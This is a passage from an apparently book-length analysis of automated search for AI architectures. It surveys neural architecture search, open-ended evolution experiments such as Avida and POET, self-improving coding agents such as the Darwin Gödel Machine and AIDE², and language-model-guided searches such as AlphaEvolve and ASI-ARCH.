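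The search trained 12,800 candidates, 800 at a time, each on its own graphics chip (GPU). *Neural Architecture Search* reports that the search took two weeks, while *AutoML* (2019), another survey, reports 28 days, so it used between 11,200 and 22,400 GPU-days.

The best design got 4.47% of the test images wrong, against 3.74% for DenseNet, a hand-designed network. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which lowered the error to 3.65%, but a newer DenseNet had already reached 3.46%. They had also set the position of two layers by hand and tuned the winner's training settings. In a simpler version of the search, the error rose from 5.50% to 6.01% when the controller also had to choose how far each filter moves at a time.

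A second search looked for a recurrent cell, the unit that language models of the period applied to each word in turn. It tried about 15,000 of some 6 × 10^16 possible cells. The best one reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a standard text collection, beating the previous record of 66.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. But Zoph and Le had modelled the search space on the LSTM, a cell that people designed in 1997, and the winner partly resembled it. A year later, the LSTM itself reached 57.3, after other researchers had found better ways to train it, according to a comparison in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018).

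### Evolution with ageing

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) replaced the controller with random mutation. It used the search space from *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), a follow-up to the first controller search. In this space, people decide that the network will be a stack of small modules, called cells, and choose the number of cells and their width. The search designs only the inside of two cells, one that preserves the size of the image and one that shrinks it. Each cell has five steps, and each step takes two earlier results, applies one of eight operations to each, and adds the outcomes.

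The search begins by training 100 random architectures. Then it repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw 25 architectures at random from the population and copy the most accurate.
2. Make one random change to the copy, usually by rewiring an input or swapping an operation.
3. Train and score the new architecture, and add it to the population.
4. Remove the oldest member of the population.

Evolutionary searches more commonly remove a poor performer than the oldest member. Because training is noisy, a mediocre architecture can then score well by luck, stay in the population for the whole search and fill it with descendants. With ageing, which removes the oldest member, every trained network soon disappears, and an architecture can last only if new copies of it keep scoring well after training. Real and colleagues offered this explanation as a conjecture, but ageing did help in an artificial problem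 whose only difficulty was noise.

The search trained 20,000 candidates on 450 GPUs in about a week. Real and colleagues enlarged the winner and trained it on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It classified 82.8% of images correctly. The best hand-designed network in their comparison, which was about the same size and used more computing per image, classified 81.5% correctly. A much larger version of the winner reached 83.9%, a record at the time.

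This is a success for blind search, because random changes and selection produced a network with about 7% fewer errors than expert designers had achieved after years of work on the problem. A controller searching the same space had reached 82.7%, so the choice of search method made little difference to the final accuracy. Both methods found better networks than random search, and evolution improved faster early on.

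### Many candidates in one network

Both searches trained every candidate from scratch, then discarded its weights. Pham and colleagues avoided this with ENAS, which puts every candidate inside one large network. Each candidate is a path through that network, and candidates share weights where their paths overlap. The program first trains the shared weights, using a different candidate for each small batch of images. It then holds the weights fixed and trains a controller to pick paths that score well on validation data. It repeats these two steps many times, then retrains the best path from scratch.

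"Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing" describes a search method tested on one space of about 10^29 whole networks and another of about 10^11 pairs of cells. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, less than a thousandth of the chip time of earlier searches. A network built from the best cells it found had an error rate of 2.89% on CIFAR-10 when trained with CutOut, which blanks out a random square of each training image.

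Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, did away with the controller as well. At each connection in a cell, their network applies all the possible operations at once and mixes the results:

output = Σ p_o × o(x), where p_o = exp(α_o) ÷ Σ exp(α_o′)

Here o(x) is the result of applying operation o to the input x, and p_o is its share of the mixture. The shares start out equal. The numbers α vary smoothly, so the program can use calculus to adjust them, as it does for the weights. The program alternates between adjusting α to reduce the error on validation data and adjusting the weights to reduce the error on training data. At the end, it keeps the operations with the largest shares and retrains the resulting network.

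DARTS searched a space of about 10^18 designs in four runs of one GPU-day each, and its best cell had an error of 2.76%. It did less well on other data. Among networks small enough for a phone, the DARTS design had an error of 26.7% on ImageNet, slightly worse than the 26.3% of a hand-designed network. A recurrent cell that DARTS found on one text collection had a perplexity of 55.7 there, close to the best hand-designed models. On a larger collection, the same cell had a perplexity of 69.6, worse than the 63.3 of a hand-designed model. Liu and colleagues suggested that the first collection was too small for the design to transfer well.

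Sharing weights between candidates means that scoring them takes less compute, but the scores are less reliable. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) explains that no candidate can perform at its best with weights that must also suit the others. In experiments from *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), the candidate that looked best with shared weights typically ranked only 15th to 19th after proper training. In a comparison by Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026), two weight-sharing methods, ENAS and the original DARTS, chose networks with about 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while random search reached 93.7% in the same search space. Several later versions of DARTS corrected this and came within 0.01 points of the best design in the space.

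### Random search came close

Early papers made search look better by comparing it with very little random sampling. Pham and colleagues trained one random design from each of their search spaces, and Liu and colleagues sampled 24 for images and eight for text. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search about as much computing as DARTS and stopped training poor designs early. Each random design got one pass through the data, the best quarter got four times as much training, and so on. They tested more than 700 designs this way in nine GPU-days.

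They also tried random search with shared weights, which is roughly ENAS without the controller. Their comparison for CIFAR-10, in which every network trained with CutOut, includes a variant that Real and colleagues evolved in a larger search space:

| How people or programs found the network | Parameters | Search cost (GPU-days) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution (Real and colleagues) | 2.8 million | 3,150 | 2.55% |
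| Human design | 26.2 million | Unknown | 2.56% |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 3.3 million | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with shared weights | 4.3 million | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| ENAS, best result | 4.6 million | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| Random search with early stopping | 2.2 million | 9 | 3.03% |

On text, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5 (lower is better), beating DARTS. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the random search with different random numbers, it scored 56.5, so its two runs differed by more than the original run differed from DARTS. A hand-designed model beat both methods with 54.4. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers that had introduced new NAS methods at leading conferences since 2018, and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

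The more sophisticated searches had a small advantage over random search. Evolution and DARTS both beat it on images, and *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a survey, treats it as the less efficient method. But evolution used more than 300 times as many GPU-days as random search with shared weights, and its error was only 0.3 points lower. Evolution's clearest gain over human design was in size. It found a network that matched the accuracy of a human-designed one with nine times as many parameters.

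### What people had already decided

If random designs do almost as well as the ones a search finds, most of their quality must come from what all the designs have in common. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared the architectures found by eight search methods with random ones from the same search space, training both in the same way. Across five image datasets, the random architectures did better on average in 13 of the 40 comparisons.

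The training recipe mattered far more than the search. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain from any of the eight search methods was 0.69 percentage points, while switching from the plainest recipe to the most elaborate one added more than three. With the best recipe, one of just eight random architectures reached 98.15% accuracy, a quarter of a point below the record. Older results show the same pattern. Without CutOut, the best controller-designed network had an error of 3.41%, close to the hand-designed DenseNet's 3.46%, and adding CutOut to its training lowered that to 2.65%.

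Yang and colleagues also fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space. Their accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. Replacing the available operations with a deliberately poor set lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. Accuracy seems to have depended mainly on the arrangement of cells, which people had designed. The differences between scores were also small enough to be largely noise. When the researchers trained 32 architectures twice, changing only the random seed, about a quarter of all pairs of architectures swapped order.

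Each of the eight methods took little compute, less than four GPU-days, so these results don't show that a search as large as the one by Real and colleagues was pointless. They do support Brooks's demand that researchers count the human ingenuity that goes into a search. Experts had chosen search spaces in which bad networks were hard to find, and this choice made exceptional networks hard to find too.

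### Searching from basic arithmetic

Some researchers tried to remove the experts' choices. AutoML-Zero, a Google project that Esteban Real and colleagues published in 2020, searched over complete learning algorithms. Each candidate was a short program with one part to set up the memory, one to make a prediction, and one to learn from the answer. All three parts started out empty, and evolution with ageing filled them with instructions from a list of about 65 simple mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The researchers did not supply neural networks or a method for training them.

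On artificial problems that a small neural network could solve, AutoML-Zero rediscovered two-layer neural networks and backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight should change. It then evolved algorithms to tell apart pairs of image classes from CIFAR-10, with each image reduced to a short list of numbers. The best one contained several known techniques, including adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights over time. It was about 84% accurate on unseen pairs, while a hand-designed two-layer network reached 82%.

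AutoML-Zero is the best evidence from this period that blind search can find ideas nobody put into it. But people had supplied the three-part structure, the vectors and matrices, and small tasks on which programs could run quickly. They had also known about backpropagation since at least the 1980s, and the tasks were far easier than sorting full images into ten classes. Jeong and colleagues call the cost prohibitive.

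In 2024, Linus Ericsson and colleagues introduced einspace, a search space that defines networks by a grammar, much as rules of syntax define sentences. A module can be a single operation, a sequence of modules, or several modules side by side whose results are merged. The grammar can generate convolutional networks, transformers and many designs that nobody has tried.

Jeong and colleagues compare einspace with other methods on two sets of tasks. On the first set, a search that began with a standard hand-designed network improved on it in seven of ten tasks, but beat the networks experts had designed for each task in only three. On the second, the best einspace variant for each task had an average error of 19.2%, against 15.0% for the best of six conventional methods. Nearly all of that gap came from one task, and einspace was much better at another task, identifying which language words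 came from. A wider search space sometimes helped, but it didn't reliably produce better networks. The searches tried only 500 candidates when they began with a known design, or 1,000 without one, which is very few for such a large space. Jeong and colleagues add that people have to design the grammar, so the manual work shifts to that step.

### Searches that started from the transformer

A different group at Google, led by David So, tried to improve the transformer with evolutionary search. The search began with the original transformer and scored its variants on English-to-German translation. The resulting design, the Evolved Transformer (2019), combined attention, which lets a transformer draw on any part of a text, with convolutions and a branching structure. It matched the quality of a large transformer while using 37.6% fewer parameters.

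Primer (2021) came from a search over the lower-level operations that make up a transformer, with language modelling as the test. Most of its benefit came from two small changes. One squared the output of a common activation function, a simple formula that a network applies to each neuron's value. The other added a short convolution inside the attention mechanism. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer needed about a third as much training computation as a transformer to reach the same performance. If methods improve threefold a year, as in the record that Alexander reviewed, that gain equals about a year of ordinary progress.

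Some of these changes lasted. Nvidia used Primer's squared activation in its Nemotron-4 language models. A search at Google in 2017 also found an activation function called swish, which other researchers had already proposed under another name. Many leading open models, including Meta's Llama series, use a version of it. But most language models left out Primer's convolutions, and the Evolved Transformer as a whole did not replace the original. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), another Google team tested many proposed changes to the transformer, including the evolved version, under the same conditions and found that most brought no meaningful improvement.

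### Why no search found the next transformer

No search in this period found anything as important as the transformer, which eight researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The searches used very little computing by the standards of this debate. The K40 chips used in the first two searches could each run at about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s at most, so even 22,400 GPU-days come to less than 10^22 FLOP. The 700,000-chip data centre described earlier could do that in about half a minute, and Cotra's estimate of the computation done by evolution is at least 10^19 times larger.

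Within the usual search spaces, however, more computing would have achieved almost nothing. The space in one benchmark, NAS-Bench-201, is so small that researchers trained all 15,625 of its designs, so the best result a search could find there is known. Yoshimura and colleagues report that the best design is 94.37% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.97% for a standard hand-designed network. On two harder sets of images, the advantage grows to 2.7 and 3.7 percentage points, which is still nothing like a new kind of architecture. These spaces offered operations such as convolution and pooling (which summarises neighbouring values) but not attention, so no search within them could have produced a transformer. Narrow spaces are still in use. *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (November 2026) builds its candidates from the same kind of cell, with operations from a fixed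 list.

The test also used too little data. Even if a search had proposed a transformer, it would probably have discarded the design after testing it on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. In the 2020 paper that introduced the vision transformer, the model did slightly worse than convolutional networks after training on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, and better after training on as many as 300 million. A search for recurrent cells would have had a similar problem, because its text collection had only about a million words.

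The searches were therefore limited first by narrow spaces and weak tests, and then by too little computing. AutoML-Zero searched a much wider space and, after using a great deal of computing, had reached ideas from the 1980s. A stronger test would have required far more computing for each candidate. A single pass through 300 million images takes about 6,000 times as much computing as a pass through CIFAR-10, even if the images and networks are no larger. The searches that began with the transformer avoided much of this computing because they started from a design that people had already found.

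## Whether open-ended search keeps improving

A search that keeps only the best scorers on a fixed test can discard a design that would have led to something better. Some researchers therefore drop the fixed goal and reward novelty instead. They hope such a search could keep producing new and learnable things, as evolution seems to have done.

### Rewarding new behaviour in a maze

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed novelty search, which ignores the goal. In one experiment, small neural networks steered a simulated robot through a maze, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the exit. An evolutionary program mutated the networks and gradually added neurons and connections, so it searched over architectures as well as weights.

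The conventional version scored each network by how close its robot was to the exit when time ran out. In the harder of two mazes, that score was misleading because some dead ends came close to the exit. A robot that drove into one of them scored well, while a robot that took the right route but didn't get far along it scored badly.

Novelty search instead compared the robot's final position with those of other robots:

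novelty = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_k) ÷ k

Here d_1 to d_k are the distances to the k nearest final positions, among the current population and an archive of robots that were novel in their time. A robot that ended up somewhere new got a high score whether or not it was nearer the exit. Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times on each maze:

| What the program rewarded | Easier maze, runs solved | Harder maze, runs solved |
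|---|---|---|
| A new final position | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 | 3 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 | 4 |

On the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while the conventional search, which rewarded closeness to the exit, needed about 56,000. On the harder maze, the conventional search did no better than random selection.

Novelty search worked because the maze's walls limited where a robot could end up. Once robots had reached all the nearby places, the only new ones were further along. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the harder maze's walls, a robot could reach a new place by wandering into empty space, and novelty search found the exit in only 5 of 100 runs. The result also depended on what they counted as new. When they treated all robots at the same distance from the exit as alike, novelty search solved the original harder maze in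 only 11 of 40 runs.

In a search for general intelligence, it is much less clear what should count as a new behaviour. A robot's behaviour in a maze can be reduced to a position on a map, but nobody has a comparable map of ways to think. A search that rewarded every difference between two networks could keep finding new networks indefinitely without finding more capable ones.

### New and learnable

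Rewarding novelty alone can favour noise, because a screen full of random static almost never shows the same picture twice. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, therefore define open-endedness by what an observer can learn. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be designs, strategies for a game or anything else. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts artifact number T, and ℓ(t, T) measures the error. The system is open-ended to that observer if it meets two conditions:

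- **Novelty.** For every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability.** For every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

E is the average over any randomness. Novelty means that something harder to predict is still to come, however much the observer has seen. Learnability means that seeing more of the sequence makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

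A hypothetical workshop that releases one machine a week would meet both conditions. Each machine contains every kind of part in the previous one plus one new kind, so the tenth machine has ten kinds. The observer's error is the number of kinds in a machine that they haven't seen before. After three weeks, the error would be 7 for the tenth machine and 47 for the fiftieth. After eight weeks, it would fall to 2 and 42.

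Suppose the workshop runs out of new kinds of machine after the tenth. The fiftieth machine is then no harder to predict than the tenth, and the observer has nothing left to learn after ten weeks. If the workshop instead published the results of ten coin tosses each week, the observer would guess five wrong on average, however many earlier results they had studied.

| Average error | Item 10, after seeing 3 | Item 50, after seeing 3 | Item 10, after seeing 8 | Item 50, after seeing 8 |
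|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses (noise) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only ten kinds of part (finished puzzle) | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Always a new kind of part (open-ended) | 7 | 47 | 2 | 42 |

The definition doesn't require the artifacts to get better. The workshop qualifies even if its machines do nothing useful, so a search could meet both conditions forever without getting any closer to general intelligence. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what is interesting by choosing the error measure.

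Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer's limits. Someone reading Wikipedia in a sensible order might find it open-ended until they began to forget the earlier articles. If a system's products became too complicated for people to learn from, it would stop being open-ended to people, although a more capable observer might still learn from it. Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. Since every experiment ends, this limited definition is more useful for judging experiments.

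### Artificial worlds that run out

In the early 1990s, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a world of short computer programs that copy themselves. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* treats processor time as the programs' energy and memory as their material. Random errors changed the programs, and the system had no fitness function apart from survival. When memory filled up, it deleted old or faulty programs.

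Ray started with a single program that could only copy itself. Its descendants included parasites that borrowed other programs' copying instructions, hosts immune to them, and hyper-parasites that stole the parasites' processor time. Some hyper-parasites then began to cooperate. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, cheats then emerged that accepted control of the processor from the cooperators and never passed it on.

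This range of behaviour is impressive for a search without a goal, but Ray thought it fell far short of the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared over 500 million years ago. Tierra's programs got better at copying themselves and exploiting one another, but their environment allowed little else.

According to *Digital Evolution*, the physicist Christoph Adami regarded Tierra as a proof of concept and wanted a system for controlled experiments, like the ones the biologist Richard Lenski ran on bacteria. The result was Avida, in which programs also get extra processor time for performing logic operations. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how complexity evolves.

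The researchers rewarded nine logic functions with faster execution, from a doubling of a program's speed for the simplest to a 32-fold increase for the hardest, called EQU. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and reports where they match. The shortest version they could write took 19 instructions, and with 26 instructions to choose from, there are about 8 × 10^26 sequences of that length. The ancestor could copy itself but performed none of the nine functions.

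EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The lineages that reached it took 51 to 721 steps, counting only generations in which the offspring differed genetically from its parent. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions and lost the function if any one of 35 was removed. Simpler functions also used 22 of those 35, so EQU had evolved largely from existing parts.

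One step in that lineage supports the case against always keeping the best scorer. A mutation disabled a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation of this kind.

The populations still needed rewards for some simpler functions, though no particular one was essential. When one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded, EQU evolved in 34% of populations, not much less often than before. When only EQU was rewarded, it evolved in none of 50 populations.

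People wrote this list of rewards, which ended with EQU. The population studied most closely eventually performed all nine functions. It then had no new rewards left to earn, and its programs could gain an advantage only by copying themselves more efficiently.

Competitors that also evolve could supply new challenges without anyone having to list them. A later Avida study, *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, makes this case. A program could also invent the challenges. Clune, who wants to automate the creation of learning environments, helped develop POET, which pairs each simulated walker in a population with its own obstacle course.

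As Hughes and colleagues explain, POET makes small changes to the courses and looks for ones that some walkers handle much better than others. It trains each walker on its own course and periodically tries moving walkers to other courses. Some walkers learned to cross courses that they could not have learned by training on them directly, because they had picked up the necessary skills elsewhere. The changes are unpredictable, which makes the courses novel, but each course resembles its parent closely enough to be learnable.

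However, POET can create only courses that its description of terrain allows, and Hughes and colleagues expect it to stall once a walker can cross them all. They describe a similar limit for AdA, an agent that learned to play games in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks. A program kept choosing the tasks from which AdA could learn the most, and AdA's range of abilities grew steadily. That growth began to level off after about a month of training. Both a larger network and a larger set of tasks helped AdA handle more situations, so the agent and its world each contributed to the limit.

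AlphaGo avoided this problem for longer by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that were new to expert players and that people could learn from, although all of these strategies were for Go.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Computer code is a much larger search space than obstacle courses, since a general programming language can express any computation. In the early 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. In practice, such proofs are almost never possible for realistic AI systems.

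In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. Their system improves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code that gives the model tools and instructions and controls what happens next. The search began with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files.

In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent examines records of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own harness. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Any agent in the archive can be picked in later rounds.

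After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. The best agent scored only 30.7% on the whole of Polyglot. That is still more than double the original score, but the gain is about a third smaller than on the 50 tasks.

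Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the system removed. In one version, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to the harness couldn't help with later ones. Progress was good at first but soon slowed. Another version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, which made it hard to recover from a bad change. Both versions ended with lower scores than the full system. The full system's best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, much as EQU sometimes depended on a harmful mutation.

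The improvements also helped with a different language model and on a different benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the original harness solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The harness that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the original score on Polyglot, to 28.9%. The harness that evolved on Polyglot made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%.

The language model, the tasks and the rules for running the archive stayed the same throughout the search, and the agents couldn't edit those rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could retrain its own model, but they left this out because of the cost. The search was also guided, since a model trained on human code wrote every change. Some of the changes would have been familiar to people who build coding agents, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making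 several attempts and choosing the best.

Later systems altered more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants' performance instead of its own score. Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that proposes changes, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls them and a similar system "fully open-ended". But Hughes and colleagues' definition requires a system to keep producing new and learnable results, which the freedom to edit everything doesn't guarantee.

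### AIDE² and the question of recursion

In September 2026 the company Weco AI applied the same idea to agents that do AI research, in a system called AIDE² (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). An inner agent tries to improve a piece of code, given a way of measuring it and a fixed budget. The tasks include training models and writing algorithms for optimisation puzzles. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's harness, and AIDE² accepts the rewrite if the inner agent's average score rises. That score comes from data the inner agent never sees, which makes it harder to raise the score by overfitting.

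The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, and AIDE² accepted seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The original agent always built on its best solution so far. The final one alternates between five strategies and gives the language model short summaries of earlier attempts instead of the full history.

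Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the search. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four. One benchmark involved improving a physics-based weather model, a task unlike anything in the search. Both evolved versions they tested found nearly the same large improvement in all three attempts, while the original agent and the engineers' agent each found a comparable one at most once.

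However, the gains didn't keep growing on two of the four benchmarks, including the weather task. On those two, the other evolved version, from step 47, about halfway through the run, did better than the final agent.

Each agent's language model stayed fixed, as did the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting a rewrite. The outer agent, which was the engineers' own, also stayed fixed, so in the main run AIDE² improved an AI researcher but didn't use the improved version to make further improvements.

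Srikanth and colleagues tested that step separately. They ran the search three times for 50 steps with the evolved agent from step 47 in the outer role, and compared these runs with three led by the engineers' agent. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The evolved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers consider the comparison inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. The evolved agent was roughly as good at making improvements as the engineers' agent, with no clear sign that it was better.

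### Whether the gains carry over

Many other groups have reported self-improving systems, most of them in 2026. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 114 such studies, 90 of which described their own system as recursive self-improvement. Of those 90, 60% tested the result on tasks that had not been used to select it. Only 22% ran the whole process at least twice and checked the results independently. An AI assistant did most of the work of classifying the studies, and in a random sample that people checked, the figures were 45% and 14%.

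Repeated runs matter because a search can appear to improve through luck alone. Suppose none of N proposals is any better than the original, and the scores differ only by independent noise. The second score has a one in two chance of being the highest so far, the third has a one in three chance, and so on:

expected number of accepted changes = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

Luck alone would produce an average of 4.2 accepted changes from 99 proposals. AIDE² accepted seven changes in its main run, then two and four in two further runs, an average of 4.3. The number of accepted changes is therefore no evidence that AIDE² improved anything. The four separate benchmarks are much better evidence, because luck in the selection wouldn't carry over to them.

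Showing that a system has become better at improving is even harder. Its later changes may be larger only because there was more room for improvement. A fair test gives an earlier and a later version of the improver the same starting system and the same budget. Chen and colleagues found that only four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver had run such a test. In one of them, MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. This is better evidence of recursive improvement than a rising score, but it covers only one comparison.

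Chen and colleagues also list cases in which progress on the development tasks was misleading. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another evolving coding agent, raised its score on its 60 development tasks from 50.8% to 93.2% but gained only 10 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. A robotics system kept accepting changes that passed its tests, yet never completed its target task in 123 rounds.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, published in November, measured how far improvements carry over. They let three self-improvement methods practise on six games while keeping the language model fixed. This gave 18 combinations of method and game, except in the last test, which used only Hyperagents:

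| Where the researchers tested the improved agent | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|
| The same tasks again | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks in the same game, at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| A different game needing the same main ability | 9 of 18 |
| A game needing a different main ability | 5 of 8 |

The agents usually learned something useful beyond the tasks they had practised on. But in a different game that needed the same main ability, only half improved, while seven got worse and two stayed the same. The samples are small, and two of the games had only five test tasks each. Still, AIDE²'s success on four new benchmarks doesn't seem typical.

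Most of the changes that the agents kept were advice specific to one game. None altered the improvement process, although Hyperagents had permission to edit it. In a further experiment on one game, Xu and colleagues explicitly encouraged a variant to edit the process. It scored 1.326, compared with 1.207 when the process stayed fixed.

### No search without a ceiling so far

No experiment of finite length could show that an artificial system can keep improving indefinitely, but experiments can show how long improvement lasts and what stops it. Avida ran out of rewards, and AdA began to reach the limits of its tasks and its network. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² ran for only days or weeks, so nobody knows exactly where they would have stalled.

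Improvement will probably hit a ceiling because the language model is fixed. A better harness lets a model use more of its ability, but Zhang and colleagues accept that the model's capabilities limit what their system can do. A system that retrained its model could escape this limit, though it might meet others. Chen and colleagues describe ECG-RSI, which revises the data used to train a model. Its average gains on outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when scores fell on three of the seven benchmarks. Three rounds are too few to establish a ceiling.

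Biological evolution and human technology have kept producing new things for much longer. Each new thing changes the world and creates further problems to solve. Artificial worlds have done this only within narrow limits that people set.

In the experiments so far, simple worlds ran out of useful challenges long before anything like general intelligence appeared. This suggests that brute-force search for general intelligence would take more compute than the low estimates for replaying evolution, which assume a simulated world that takes little compute to run.

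## Architecture search guided by language models

A guided search can use a language model to generate the next candidate architecture instead of making a random change. The model was trained on much of the published research on neural networks, including reports of what worked and what didn't.

This suggests a middle position, whose supporters agree with the critics that a search needs knowledge of its field but think language models can now provide it, so people don't have to supply it by hand. On this view, automated search already works with far less computing than evolution used.

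### Language models in place of random mutation

Many of these searches follow the design of AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs and their scores. In each round, it gives a language model some of the better programs and prompts it to change the code, then runs the new program and stores its score. Selection works much as in any evolutionary search, but a model that has learned to program writes the mutations.

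*ArchAgent* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to computer chip design. A language model rewrites the rule that determines which data a processor drops from its fast memory when that memory is full. A simulator scores the rule, mainly by how many instructions the processor completes per clock cycle.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, call this the first improvement on Volker Strassen's algorithm in 56 years. They also point out that each of AlphaEvolve's trials usually changes only one function or a short stretch of code and can be scored quickly. Testing an architecture, by contrast, means training a network, often after changes throughout a large body of code. Xu and colleagues conclude that architecture search "cannot afford to explore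 blindly" and needs knowledge of the field from the start.

### How ASI-ARCH works

The same research group had already built ASI-ARCH, a system for designing architectures. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes its search for better linear-attention designs. Standard attention compares every token in a text with the others, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the computation, but the summary loses some detail. The search began with DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers.

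According to Xu and colleagues, ASI-ARCH also had about 150 notes taken from 100 papers on linear attention and related designs. Each round had five steps:

1. The program picks a parent at random from the ten best designs so far, and four examples from the next forty.
2. A language model gets summaries of earlier results along with relevant notes. It proposes a change to the parent and writes the code.
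3. Further checks reject proposals that repeat earlier ones or contain basic errors, such as letting the network see the word it is supposed to predict.
4. The program trains and tests the new network. If the code crashes, the language model gets the error log and tries to fix it.
5. A language model writes an analysis of the result for use in later rounds.

The fitness function combined three scores:

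fitness = [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge's rating] ÷ 3

Here σ is an S-shaped function that magnifies small improvements and caps large ones. The judge was another language model, which rated each design for qualities such as originality, complexity and correctness. Liu and colleagues added it because a search guided only by numerical scores may raise them without improving the design. But this made a third of every candidate's score depend on a language model's judgment of what a good architecture looks like.

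The candidates had 20 million parameters and trained on 1 billion tokens, the same as the small candidate used earlier to calculate the price of a search. In a later comparison, a DeltaNet of this size averaged 32% on eight common benchmarks, about the same as random guessing, so the loss was probably a better guide to a candidate's quality than its benchmark scores.

ASI-ARCH also discarded any candidate whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that information had leaked into the network. This rule is a sensible way to catch errors, but it would also discard a real breakthrough of that size.

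### What ASI-ARCH found

ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments using about 20,000 GPU-hours and found 105 designs that beat DeltaNet. Liu and colleagues retrained promising candidates with 340 million parameters, then trained five finalists with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The best finalist scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet on average across a set of benchmarks. Mamba2, designed by human researchers, scored 0.34 points higher than DeltaNet.

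The comparison with Mamba2 makes the gain look more impressive than it is. Mamba2 belongs to a different family of architectures, and its designers weren't trying to improve DeltaNet, so the 0.34 points don't measure what people could achieve at ASI-ARCH's task.

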